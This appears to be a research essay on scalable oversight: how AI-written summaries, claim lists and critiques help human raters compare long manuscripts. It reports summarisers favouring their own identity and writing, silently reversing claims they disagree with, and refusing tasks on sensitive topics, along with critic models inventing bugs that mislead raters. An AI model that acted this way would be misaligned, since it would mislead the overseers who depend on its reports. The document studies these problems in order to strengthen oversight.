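Each summary is made from the one before it, so information about a passage that is left out at one stage can't be regained unless a later input repeats it. Novels often repeat things. A promise made in chapter 2 has another chance of reaching the summary if a character recalls it in chapter 30. Details that the author mentions once and trusts the reader to remember are most at risk.

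Errors also arise at the lowest level, where the model has the least context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Summaries at every higher level could then repeat the mistake.

The raters' most common complaint was that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a car crash and watches over her family and her best friend, Mo. One summary has Mo die in the crash and then attend a wedding two paragraphs later. Readers gave it 2 out of 7. A summary of *Transcendent Kingdom* splits the narrator's brother into two people, Buzz and Nana, who each die of an overdose. A rater who hadn't read either book might notice a dead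 character attending a wedding, but the second error is harder to notice because a family could plausibly lose two brothers this way.

A summary can also fail when every step is done correctly. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which love or resentment builds up through many small details. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary omits one of the book's main themes. Clues in a mystery have the same problem, since they seem unimportant until the end. More careful raters would not help in either case, because each omission is correct given what they can see.

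The model also handled flashbacks and scene changes badly, left out the invented worlds of fantasy and science fiction, and gave more attention to the early parts of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president. Summaries will lose less of a manuscript told in order in a familiar setting than of one that moves back and forth in time through an invented world, so raters who read only the summaries will tend to favour the conventional book.

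Training on the higher levels should have taught the model to correct some of this, but it made little difference. The last large model that Wu and colleagues trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before, and they could not say why. This is probably partly because summaries got worse towards the top and raters agreed less with one another when the text they were given was less coherent, so the feedback was worst at the level that mattered most. The mix of tasks may also have been wrong, since only about a third of the training tasks came from the bottom level, which accounts for nearly all the summaries in a real tree. But neither explanation fits well with the last model being worse at every level, and Wu and colleagues did not rule out a bug or bad luck. More training at the bottom level did generally improve the summaries at level 2.

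### What longer context windows have changed

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the 2026 model, about 500 times as large as GPT-3's, with up to 922,000 tokens of input. Both manuscripts, which total 240,000 tokens, would fit. A model given the whole chapter has the context to tell a dance from a marriage proposal, and it can, at least in principle, notice a theme that builds up over 300 pages.

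Larger context windows have not by themselves removed false statements from summaries of novels, according to *LongNovel* (2026), which tests whether models can detect such statements. It sorts the false statements into eight types, including wrong names and numbers, wrong causes and invented events.

Summaries made in a single pass also tend to favour a book's ending. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarise 150 novels and matched each sentence of the summaries to the chapters it described. They did the same with the novels' human-written plot summaries on Wikipedia. The best models covered the books well. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% of chapters on average, compared with 22% for the Wikipedia summaries and over 40% for the three smallest models. But most models gave more weight to endings than the human writers did, and more so when they had the full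 text than when they had only the title.

The slant toward the end is small on average. The typical sentence in a GPT 5.4 summary describes a point 57% of the way through the novel, compared with 54% for Wikipedia. Much of the difference comes from a jump in attention to the last few chapters, and Wikipedia's editors are not an objective standard for what matters in a book. Still, raters noticed the opposite slant in 2021. An early-weighted summary makes a manuscript that falls apart at the end look better than it is, and an end-weighted summary does the same for one that sags in the middle.

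Models can summarise some books more completely from memory than from the full text. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise 25 classics both ways, then had the same two models judge which summary was more complete. They usually chose the summary based on the full text, but preferred the one from memory in most tests on *Ulysses* and in some on *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book in the set. Both models are now old, and they judged completeness, not accuracy. Still, testing a summariser on famous books can be misleading, because a good summary may depend more on what the model remembers than on the text it was given, and it will have no memory of a new manuscript.

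A model's memory of a book can also cause mistakes. When Wu and colleagues gave their model a Harry Potter book with many of the characters renamed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. A model may make the same kind of mistake with a new manuscript that resembles a well-known series.

### Staged methods after 2021

Researchers still summarise in stages, partly because many models have smaller context windows and partly because it can give better results. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes the two usual methods. Hierarchical merging is essentially the tree from 2021. In incremental updating, the model keeps a single summary and revises it after each chunk, so earlier parts of the book go through more revisions than later ones. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, details from the opening of a 90,000-word manuscript have to be kept through nearly 60 versions of the summary, while the ending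 appears only in the last one.

*NEXUSSUM* (Kim and Kim, 2025) reports the strongest results for staging. It uses one model for three steps. The model first rewrites dialogue as description to make it clearer who did what. It then summarises the text in groups of eight scenes and joins the results. Finally, it shortens the joined summary in up to ten rounds, stopping before the summary falls below a target length. On 17 novels, these summaries scored 70.7 for similarity of meaning to human-written ones, while single-pass summaries scored 46.4 with the same model and 47.2 with GPT-4o.

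Part of that gap probably arose because the novels averaged 159,000 tokens, more than some of the single-pass models could take in, so those models would have missed the ends of some books. But the staged method also scored higher on film scripts of about 40,000 tokens, which fit easily. Longer summaries don't fully explain the difference either. On the scripts, staged summaries of about 670 words scored 63.6, compared with 57.8 for single-pass summaries of about 590 words.

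Similarity to a human summary is an indirect measure of quality. Kim and Kim also asked three experts on Korean television drama to score summaries of three series on a scale of 1 to 5. NexusSum_R is a version of NexusSum in which the model rewrites the staged summary to read more smoothly.

| | Single pass | NexusSum | NexusSum_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key events | 3.5 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.67 |
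| Readability | 4.17 | 2.17 | 3.67 |
| Average length in words | 219 | 609 | 234 |

With three series and three experts, the smaller differences mean little, but the gap in readability is large. This matters when people use such summaries to compare books, because a clumsy summary can put a rater off a well-written book. The developer should at least use the same method to summarise both manuscripts. Smoothing the text recovered most of the readability, but the accuracy score fell, as one might expect after another rewrite.

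### Keeping the original available

Errors build up most when the model can no longer consult the text it has condensed. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a paper on how AI agents store what they have done, predicts that errors grow faster than the number of rewrites if each version replaces the last, but stay roughly level if the agent keeps the original and can look things up in it.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested a small case of this. A model kept a running total of purchases and condensed its notes to a fixed size after each one. The researchers planted a wrong subtotal at the first step, and the error spread through the later totals. When the notes gave priority to the original purchases over the totals, the model could correct itself as long as the purchases fitted. Corrections began to fail after four steps and always failed after eight. A leading model failed at the same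 point as a small one because the notes no longer contained the information needed.

A 290-word summary has no room for a novel's original text, so the original has to be available somewhere else. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) gave the model selected passages from the source each time it merged summaries. The passages replaced the lower-level summaries in one version and accompanied them in another. They tested this on 194 books published after 2022 and 151 long legal cases.

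Both versions improved on the plain tree, and keeping the summaries while adding key sentences from the source gave the best results overall. Replacing the summaries gave the highest scores for faithfulness, but those scores came from programs that compare a summary with the source text, so a summary made from the source's own sentences naturally scores higher. Ou and Lapata found that good coverage still required the lower-level summaries. Combining summaries with source sentences comes close to the set-up that Wu and colleagues wanted in 2021, except that it gives the original text to the model. No human rater judged the results.

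Raters still need 12 hours to read two manuscripts, however large the model's context window is. A tree of summaries helps them even when the model could manage without one, because it shows where each statement came from. A rater who doubts a sentence in the final summary of a 90,000-word manuscript can trace it down through the levels to a passage of about 450 words in around 15 minutes, reading at most about 3,700 words on the way. This works well for a single event, such as a death or a proposal, but not for a theme spread thinly over the whole book, because there is no single passage to check.

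## Writing and checking the summaries that raters see

In a fair pair of summaries, the only differences come from the manuscripts. If one summary is longer, more fluent or more generous than the other, a rater may prefer its manuscript because of how the summary was written.

### Making a matched pair

Suppose the rater gets 2,500 words about each manuscript. A reasonable division is 1,500 words of summary, five excerpts of 150 words each, and 250 words on what the summary leaves out. The summariser receives each manuscript separately, with the same instructions:

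> Summarise this novel in 1,500 words, using only the attached text. Keep events in the order the novel presents them, and include the ending. Describe without praising or criticising. After each sentence, give the chapter and paragraph that support it.

Without a word limit, a summary's length depends on the model that writes it. When Hicke and colleagues asked nine models to use as many paragraphs as they needed, the average summary length ranged from 225 tokens for Qwen 2.5 7B to 1,257 for Llama 4 Scout, with GPT 5.4 at 1,187. Both manuscripts therefore need the same summariser as well as the same limit. The drawback of a fixed limit is that it compresses a longer book more. A 1,500-word summary has one word for every 40 in a 60,000-word manuscript, but only one for every 80 in a 120,000-word manuscript.

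A developer could also give each third of the book an equal share of the summary's words. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tried this on product reviews with Llama 3 8B. The summaries' overall similarity to their sources rose from 0.843 to 0.910, but the proportion of summaries that leaned towards the opening also rose, from 7% to 15%. Measuring coverage afterwards is safer than assuming that equal shares make it even.

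The summariser shouldn't know who wrote either manuscript. In the 72 experiments of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told some models their true identity and others a false one, and the models favoured whichever identity they had been given. Removing names from the title page, file name and prompt takes almost no effort, although it can't hide a recognisable style.

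Models can also favour their own writing without being told that it is theirs. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models such as Llama 3.1 8B scored their own answers higher than reference judgements did, though larger models did this less. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own summaries, but Llama 3.1 70B marked its own down. Both studies asked models to score texts, so they show only that a summariser might have the same bias.

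This is a reason to use a summariser other than the author model, especially when the author model wrote only one of the two manuscripts. If it wrote both, any favouritism should apply to both. The drawback is that the author model may be the best summariser available. Using a different model may also not prevent favouritism if a person wrote the other manuscript, since *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that AI judges preferred AI-written summaries to human-written ones even when the AI-written summaries came from another model.

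A program should copy the excerpts from the manuscript, because a model may tidy up the sentences. It should take them from the same points in both books, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through, so that the summariser can't pick one book's best pages and the other's worst. Some excerpts will be dull or hard to follow, and including excerpts leaves less room in the summary for the plot.

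Links to the source mainly help the people who check the summaries. The annotators in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) spent longer finding the relevant passage than on any other part of the job. But a link can lead to a real passage that doesn't support the sentence, and *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) recommends extra checks on names, numbers, negations and who said what. If a second model adds the links afterwards, some will be wrong. Hicke and colleagues tested how well models matched summary sentences to chapters, using a score out of 100 that penalises wrong and missed matches. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 88, and the cheaper one they used for the full study scored 80.

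A program can write part of the statement of omissions by listing the chapters that no summary sentence links to. The summariser can add the characters and subplots it dropped, but that list may contain mistakes too. Raters may also penalise a manuscript for a long list of omissions, even if the list is long only because the manuscript has more in it.

### When errors cancel

Let e(A) be the number of points by which the summary of A makes the manuscript look better than it is, and e(B) the same for B. Negative values mean that the summary makes the manuscript look worse. The choice formula becomes:

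P(A over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B) + e(A) − e(B)))

Equal errors therefore cancel. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which full readers favour A by one point and β = 1.

| e(A) | e(B) | A's apparent lead | One rater picks A | Majority of 9 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 93% |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 73% | 93% |
| −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% | 22% |

A summariser can treat both manuscripts the same way and still misrepresent one more than the other. For example, leaving out every dream sequence does more harm to one book's summary if only that book has dream sequences worth reading. Equal numbers of errors can also have unequal effects, since omitting one plot twist can matter more than omitting five dinner scenes.

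### False statements

Recent models write very fluent summaries, but people still write more accurate ones, so a summary that reads well may still be wrong. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources included Chinese novels, news, science and law. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who had written it, and ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

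Those averages pool novels with other texts and don't show how many statements were false. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate for novels, but for older models. The study used 16 novels, most of them published too recently (after January 2025) for the models to have memorised them, and asked for short summaries in answer to 814 questions about particular passages. GPT-4o did best overall, yet an automated check found support for only 61% to 64% of its sentences. The check compared each sentence with a single passage of about 4,000 tokens, so it may have rejected some sentences that were true of another part of the book. Developers who want a rate for current models on novels will have to measure it themselves.

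An AI checker can help, but not if it is just given the whole book. In *LongNovel*, models had to tell accurate summaries from ones with false statements. With 100,000 tokens of source text, GPT-5.2 was 74% accurate and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was 83% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A majority vote among three models was no better than the best one alone. The models sometimes mistook a rewording or a missing minor detail for a false statement.

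Checking a sentence against a short passage works much better than checking it against the full text. In tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with experts on whether a sentence was supported 91.6% of the time when it had the relevant passage. A GPT-4o checker with the full text agreed with them 52.9% of the time, and the majority vote of three crowd workers with the passage agreed 67.8% of the time.

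The checker has to receive the right passage, and one mistake shouldn't decide the result for a whole summary. *LongNovel* tested a method in which a program found a passage for each piece of the summary and rejected the summary if any piece failed. GPT-5.2 improved by only one or two percentage points. At 64,000 tokens, the weaker DeepSeek-V3 fell from 68% to 51%, probably because more verdicts meant more chances to be wrong.

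Human checkers should also work sentence by sentence, because people seem to accept a summary when most of it is right. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful overall. Five AI judges unanimously rejected at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. A reviewer rechecked samples of those sentences and confirmed 50% to 89% of them as errors.

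A model's summaries can misstate one side's claims more often than the other's. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) created 940 pairs of short documents that differed only in their central claim. The models tended to agree with the claim in one version and disagree with it in the other. All 22 model versions summarised the claim they disagreed with less faithfully, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting the claim as written 67% of the time when it disagreed and 99% when it agreed.

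On sensitive topics, Claude most often failed by refusing the task, which a developer would notice. One version of the model Tulu 3 70B silently reversed the document's claim in 47% of such cases. Instructing the models to be faithful did not solve the problem, and asking the larger models to reason first often made it worse. The documents imitated research findings, so the result may not carry over to novels. But if a rater is comparing a conventional research report with one that challenges accepted opinion, such an error could reverse the rater's choice.

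### Omissions

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a checker has to start from the source to find omissions, because an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Their method changes one fact in the source, such as a quantity, and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The drop should be larger if the summary covers that fact.

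Even short summaries can have many omissions. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained a detector on clinicians' summaries to learn which sentences from patients' records clinicians tend to include. The detector then listed important-looking sentences that an AI summary had not covered. Clinicians reviewed 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. A developer could train a similar detector on human plot summaries, though people agree less about what matters in a novel than in a medical record.

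Summaries of novels are most likely to leave out details. Deng and colleagues sorted the content of each passage into themes, supporting points and details. Depending on the model and question type, the summaries included 76% to 95% of the themes but only 11% to 38% of the details. Details from the middle of a book were up to 10 percentage points less likely to appear than details from either end. These summaries answered questions about specific passages, and a general summary of the whole book would presumably include even fewer details. Summarizing therefore hurts a novel that depends on close observation more than one with a striking premise.

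The number of omissions also depends on how a model divides the source into facts. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article, while Gemma 27B extracted 14. The same model should therefore list the facts for both manuscripts.

### Changed framing

"A patient study of grief" and "a novel in which little happens for 200 pages" could both be true of the same manuscript. But a rater who reads the first description for manuscript A and the second for manuscript B is likely to choose A.

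Alessa and colleagues measured changes of tone in four models' summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. Reversals between positive and negative made up at most 4% for any model. The most common change was from positive to neutral in the reviews and from negative to neutral in the interviews.

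Some of these differences are probably labelling errors. The texts had at most 4,000 tokens, and the models were small or are now old. Still, the pattern suggests that summaries tone down strong reactions. If both manuscripts are equally striking, weaker reactions make the raters' choices more random, as a lower β would. If only one is striking, it loses an advantage it should have had.

Warning Llama 3 8B not to alter the sentiment barely helped. The model changed the tone of 21.0% of interviews with the warning and 21.9% without it, and of 15.2% of reviews with the warning and 14.5% without it. The instruction to describe without praising or criticising may be no more effective, so developers still have to check the tone.

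*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined emphasis as well as tone in 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems. In one example, the human-written summary said a study had found that shops in South Africa sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while the AI summary described a growing scandal. The study used votes from three AI models to determine whether each summary imposed this kind of interpretation, then adjusted the results using expert labels for 320 summaries.

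Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed the news more than the human writers did. Many exceeded the human rates of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Models trained on human-written summaries of BBC articles framed less than the same models without that training, so good examples may work better than warnings. However, the systems are old, and a single sentence has little room for balance. Neither framing study measured how the changes affected readers' choices.

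### Books the summariser already knows

A developer may want to compare a new manuscript with a published novel, for example to find out whether the author model writes as well as people do. The summariser may have learned about the novel, but not the manuscript, during training.

The experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how unpredictable the effect of memory can be. For each of the 25 classics, a model wrote five summaries from memory and five from the full text, and an AI judge compared all 25 pairings. Scores ranged from −25, if the full-text summary was always judged more complete, to 25, if the summary from memory always was. Many books scored below −20. But *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the summaries, and between −25 and −3 when GPT-4.1 did. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were unfinished, which partly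 explains that book's result.

Summaries written from memory are less reliable than these completeness scores suggest. When the nine models that Hicke and colleagues tested had only a novel's title and author, about 23% of their summary sentences matched no chapter of the novel, compared with 5% when they had the text. The models skipped 42% of chapters when working from memory and 27% when working from the text. An unmatched sentence may be accurate background, but the smaller models did invent more without the text.

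Fu and colleagues told the models to use only the text provided, as the example prompt above does, but a developer can't be sure that a model will do so. A simple test is to give the summariser only the novel's title and author and ask for the plot. If it gets the plot right, the developer should compare the manuscript with a more recent novel instead.

### A checking routine for the two manuscripts

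Having people check every pair of summaries thoroughly would use up most of the time the summaries save. A developer can instead have people check ten pairs of manuscripts closely, including A and B, and use an AI checker for the rest.

1. **Sample claims.** One model splits all 20 summaries into single claims, and a program picks 20 claims at random from each.
2. **Trace them to the text.** For each claim, a person reads the linked passage and the paragraphs around it, and marks the claim as supported, unsupported or unclear. If it is unsupported, they also note whether the mistake makes the manuscript look better or worse. At three minutes a claim, this takes 20 hours.
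3. **Look for omissions.** A program picks ten passages of about 450 words from each manuscript. A person writes down anything in them that could affect a reader's choice, and only then looks for it in the summary. At four minutes a passage, this takes about 13 hours.
4. **Compare the errors on each side.** The developer compares the manuscripts that raters chose with the ones they rejected.
5. **Redo the summaries with a second model.** A summariser from another company works on the same ten pairs with the same prompt.

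The fourth step can't show much for A and B alone, because the difference between one false claim in 20 and three in 20 could easily be luck. Pooling the ten pairs gives 200 claims on each side. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Chosen manuscripts | Rejected manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 200 | 200 |
| Unsupported claims | 12 | 12 |
| Of these, make the manuscript look better | 10 | 3 |
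| Of these, make it look worse | 2 | 9 |

The error rate is 6% on both sides, but most of the errors favour the manuscripts that won. This could happen even if the summariser errs at random, because raters will tend to choose whichever manuscript the errors make look better. To find out whether the summariser favours a certain kind of book, the developer should also group the errors by something fixed in advance, such as genre or which model wrote the manuscript.

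In the fifth step, the developer first looks for important events that only one of the two summarisers included. Then three groups of five raters choose between the manuscripts in each pair, which takes the raters 50 hours in total. Two groups read the original summaries and the third reads the new ones. Even the two groups that read the same summaries won't always agree. If each rater has a 73% chance of picking A, their majorities match only about 78% of the time. But if those two groups agree on eight of the ten pairs and the third agrees with each of them on only four, the choices probably depend heavily on the summariser. Close agreement between the third group and the other two is less informative, because both summarisers can have the same weakness, such as overemphasising endings.

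The routine takes about 83 hours, most of the 108-hour budget in the manuscript example. It makes more sense when the developer will use the summariser on a large scale. Judging 3,240 pairs from summaries takes 1,080 hours, and the routine adds about 8% to that. The developer should repeat the routine after changing the prompt, the summariser or the author model, since any of these can change the errors. If the errors favour one side, the developer should correct the summaries and ask new raters to choose.

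## Lists of claims and written critiques as aids

Even with two well-checked summaries, the rater has to keep one in mind while reading the other and work out which parts correspond. A list of claims does some of that matching for the rater. A critique points the rater to specific parts of the output that may be wrong.

### How DxHF lays out two answers

DxHF, an interface by Shi and colleagues, first uses GPT-4 to split each sentence of an answer into claims. Each claim contains one piece of information, in the original words as far as possible. For example, a 23-word sentence about an actor becomes four claims: he has acting roles, he has written two short films, he has directed two short films, and he is developing his first feature.

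Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. The claims stay in their original order unless the rater clicks a button to sort them by relevance. The program also looks for claims with similar meanings in the two answers, joins them with a line and labels the line with a keyword. If both answers recommend travelling in spring, a line labelled "spring" joins the two claims so the rater can compare them directly.

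The full answers stay available. Pointing at a claim highlights the sentence it came from, and the rater can hide the lists and read only the original text.

### What the tests of DxHF found

Shi and colleagues first ran a simulation on 50 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. A language model scored either the whole answers or their individual claims for helpfulness. The choice formula then turned the scores into choices, with β ranging from 0 (random) to 10 (almost fully consistent). The version with claims, ranking and links was the most accurate at every value of β. When β was below 2, all the claim-based versions were more accurate than whole answers.

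Some of this advantage may come from summing the claims' scores. The paper describes an answer's score as the average over its claims, but its formula adds them. Suppose one answer deserves 0.7 and the other 0.6, and each has ten claims that all score the same as the whole answer. The difference is 0.1 between the whole-answer scores but 1 between the summed claim scores. With β = 1, the simulated rater picks the better answer 52% of the time from whole answers and 73% of the time from claims, even though the claims give it no new information about either answer.

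The study with people is better evidence. Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers, who each judged five pairs with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Participants chose the answer that HH-RLHF lists as preferred 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a difference of about 38 choices in 800. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Among the 138 participants who did not rate themselves completely certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

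A developer could also pay for more raters. If raters' errors were independent, a majority of three people using the ordinary display would match the dataset 67% of the time, about as often as one person using DxHF. Paying one rater for an extra eighteen seconds costs much less than paying two more raters, so DxHF is worth using if the gain holds on other material.

A smaller study of 36 people tested which features mattered. Each person made three comparisons with the full interface, three without the links, and three without the relevance shading.

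| Version | Matches in 108 choices | Average usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 72 (66.7%) | 4.31 |
| Without links | 71 (65.7%) | 3.94 |
| Without relevance shading | 68 (63.0%) | 3.81 |

The participants liked having both features, but a difference of one to four choices is too small to show that either feature made them more accurate.

### Where claim lists fall short

The main study used only ten pairs of answers. Shi and colleagues excluded questions that needed specialist knowledge and pairs that differed in length by more than 30 words. All the answers were short enough to read in full, so the results don't show what happens when raters can't read everything.

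The standard of accuracy is also a problem, because the labels in HH-RLHF come from people who compared whole answers without an aid. If DxHF helped someone notice an error that the original rater had missed, the study would count the better choice as a mistake. The results therefore show that DxHF brings people's choices closer to unaided judgements, but they can't show that it improves on those judgements, which is necessary for scalable oversight.

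Shi and colleagues say that DxHF is a poor fit for judging tone, style or overall coherence. One participant warned that a rater who studies the claims may never read the text as a whole. The lists also depend on a model's estimate of relevance, and if it regularly fades out one kind of claim, many raters will overlook the same things.

Judging a text part by part isn't always more accurate, either. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did much better when comparing whole documents than when using a checklist. However, Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the better documents' advantage over chance in those comparisons was associated with length. Some of the lawyers may have preferred documents just for being longer, and raters could favor longer lists of claims for the same reason.

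The biggest obstacle for book manuscripts is that splitting a text into claims doesn't shorten it. The four claims about the actor contain 25 words, two more than the sentence they replace. At that rate, a 90,000-word manuscript becomes nearly 16,000 claims. A developer would have to make the list from a summary instead, and the list would then omit everything the summary omits.

In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026), first author on the DxHF paper, suggests that models could summarise long outputs and mark possible problems in them. OpenAI researchers had already spent several years studying how models could mark problems.

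### Critiques of summaries in 2022

The 2022 announcement about AI-written critiques is based on experiments by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Raters looked for flaws in short summaries of passages roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Each summary answered a question about its passage, such as what a story's setting was. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including a deliberately misleading set in which each summary had a hard-to-spot flaw.

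Raters listed as many flaws as they could, unaided or with up to eight critiques from the model. Those shown critiques could adopt one with a click and then edit it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries later checked whether the raters had found the planted flaws and whether their other complaints were valid.

| | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
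| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of complaints about misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Overall, raters found about 50% more flaws with critiques than without them, and took about as long. The results on planted flaws are the strongest evidence, because a rater who accepts a false complaint from the model gets no credit for it. But even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

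Raters made more complaints, both valid and invalid, but the share that were valid barely changed. On the misleading summaries, valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Most of the additional flaws were minor. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so much of what they submitted was the model's wording.

Finding flaws is a different task from choosing between two outputs. Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people compare outputs, and measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unaided people. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate, but those written by the model gave only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. Comparisons got faster, but detecting any gain in accuracy took so much labelling that the team dropped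 the task and measured flaw-finding instead. A developer who wants better preference comparisons should give this abandoned trial at least as much weight as the main flaw-finding result.

Saunders and colleagues also found that the model was better at telling good summaries from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong with the bad ones, so its critiques left out some of what it could detect. A rater therefore can't assume that an output with a short critique has few flaws. OpenAI noted that the task wasn't hard for people, who needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary unaided.

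### Critiques of code in 2024

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested critiques on computer code, where mistakes are harder to find. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so that there were known errors to look for. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those ratings to train a reward model for CriticGPT.

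CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Many wrote few comments or didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues believe some people could outperform the model, but these reviewers came from the same pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data.

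The model also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug and the more likely it was to include a false one. They built a search method that generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + m × number of comments

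Raising m produces longer critiques that overlook fewer problems but include more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human feedback for each setting and train on it, which was too expensive.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people working with CriticGPT started from its critique, often deleting comments but seldom adding any. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. A second reviewer preferred them to an unaided person's critiques more than 60% of the time.

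McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, a second rater marked down answers that the first had called flawless only 6% of the time. Part of that difference must come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect critiques.

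OpenAI reports that raters did sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs. In the formula for errors in summaries, an invented flaw in manuscript A makes e(A) negative if raters believe it, and every rater who sees the same critique is pushed towards B in the same way. McAleese and colleagues similarly warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better author model, but didn't test this.

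The code was short, and the method was designed for errors that a critic can point to in one place. A contradiction between two chapters fits reasonably well, but a middle section that drags for a hundred pages does not.

### AI reviews at scientific conferences

Scientific conferences have since tried AI critiques on a far larger scale, though their reviewers are supposed to read the papers themselves. At AAAI-26, a major AI conference, all 22,977 papers that reached full review got a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system produced all the AI reviews in under a day for less than $1 a paper. It examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review with strengths and weaknesses, criticised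 the draft and revised it. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

Among those who answered a voluntary survey, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points above the human ones for spotting technical errors, but also 0.38 points more likely to overemphasise minor issues. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

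Biswas and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had a model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those that concerned a paper's significance. If AI critics have the same weakness with fiction, they may reliably report a wrong date in a novel but miss that the novel has little substance.

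The pilot doesn't show that reviewers made better decisions. Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, while 55.6% disagreed that it had. No one checked whether members were right when they ignored the AI review. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group without one.

Two other conferences ran randomised experiments, but neither tested AI critiques of the papers. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on the reviews, for example by asking reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports that 26.6% of the reviewers who got this feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative than the originals, though the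 system wasn't designed to raise new points about a paper.

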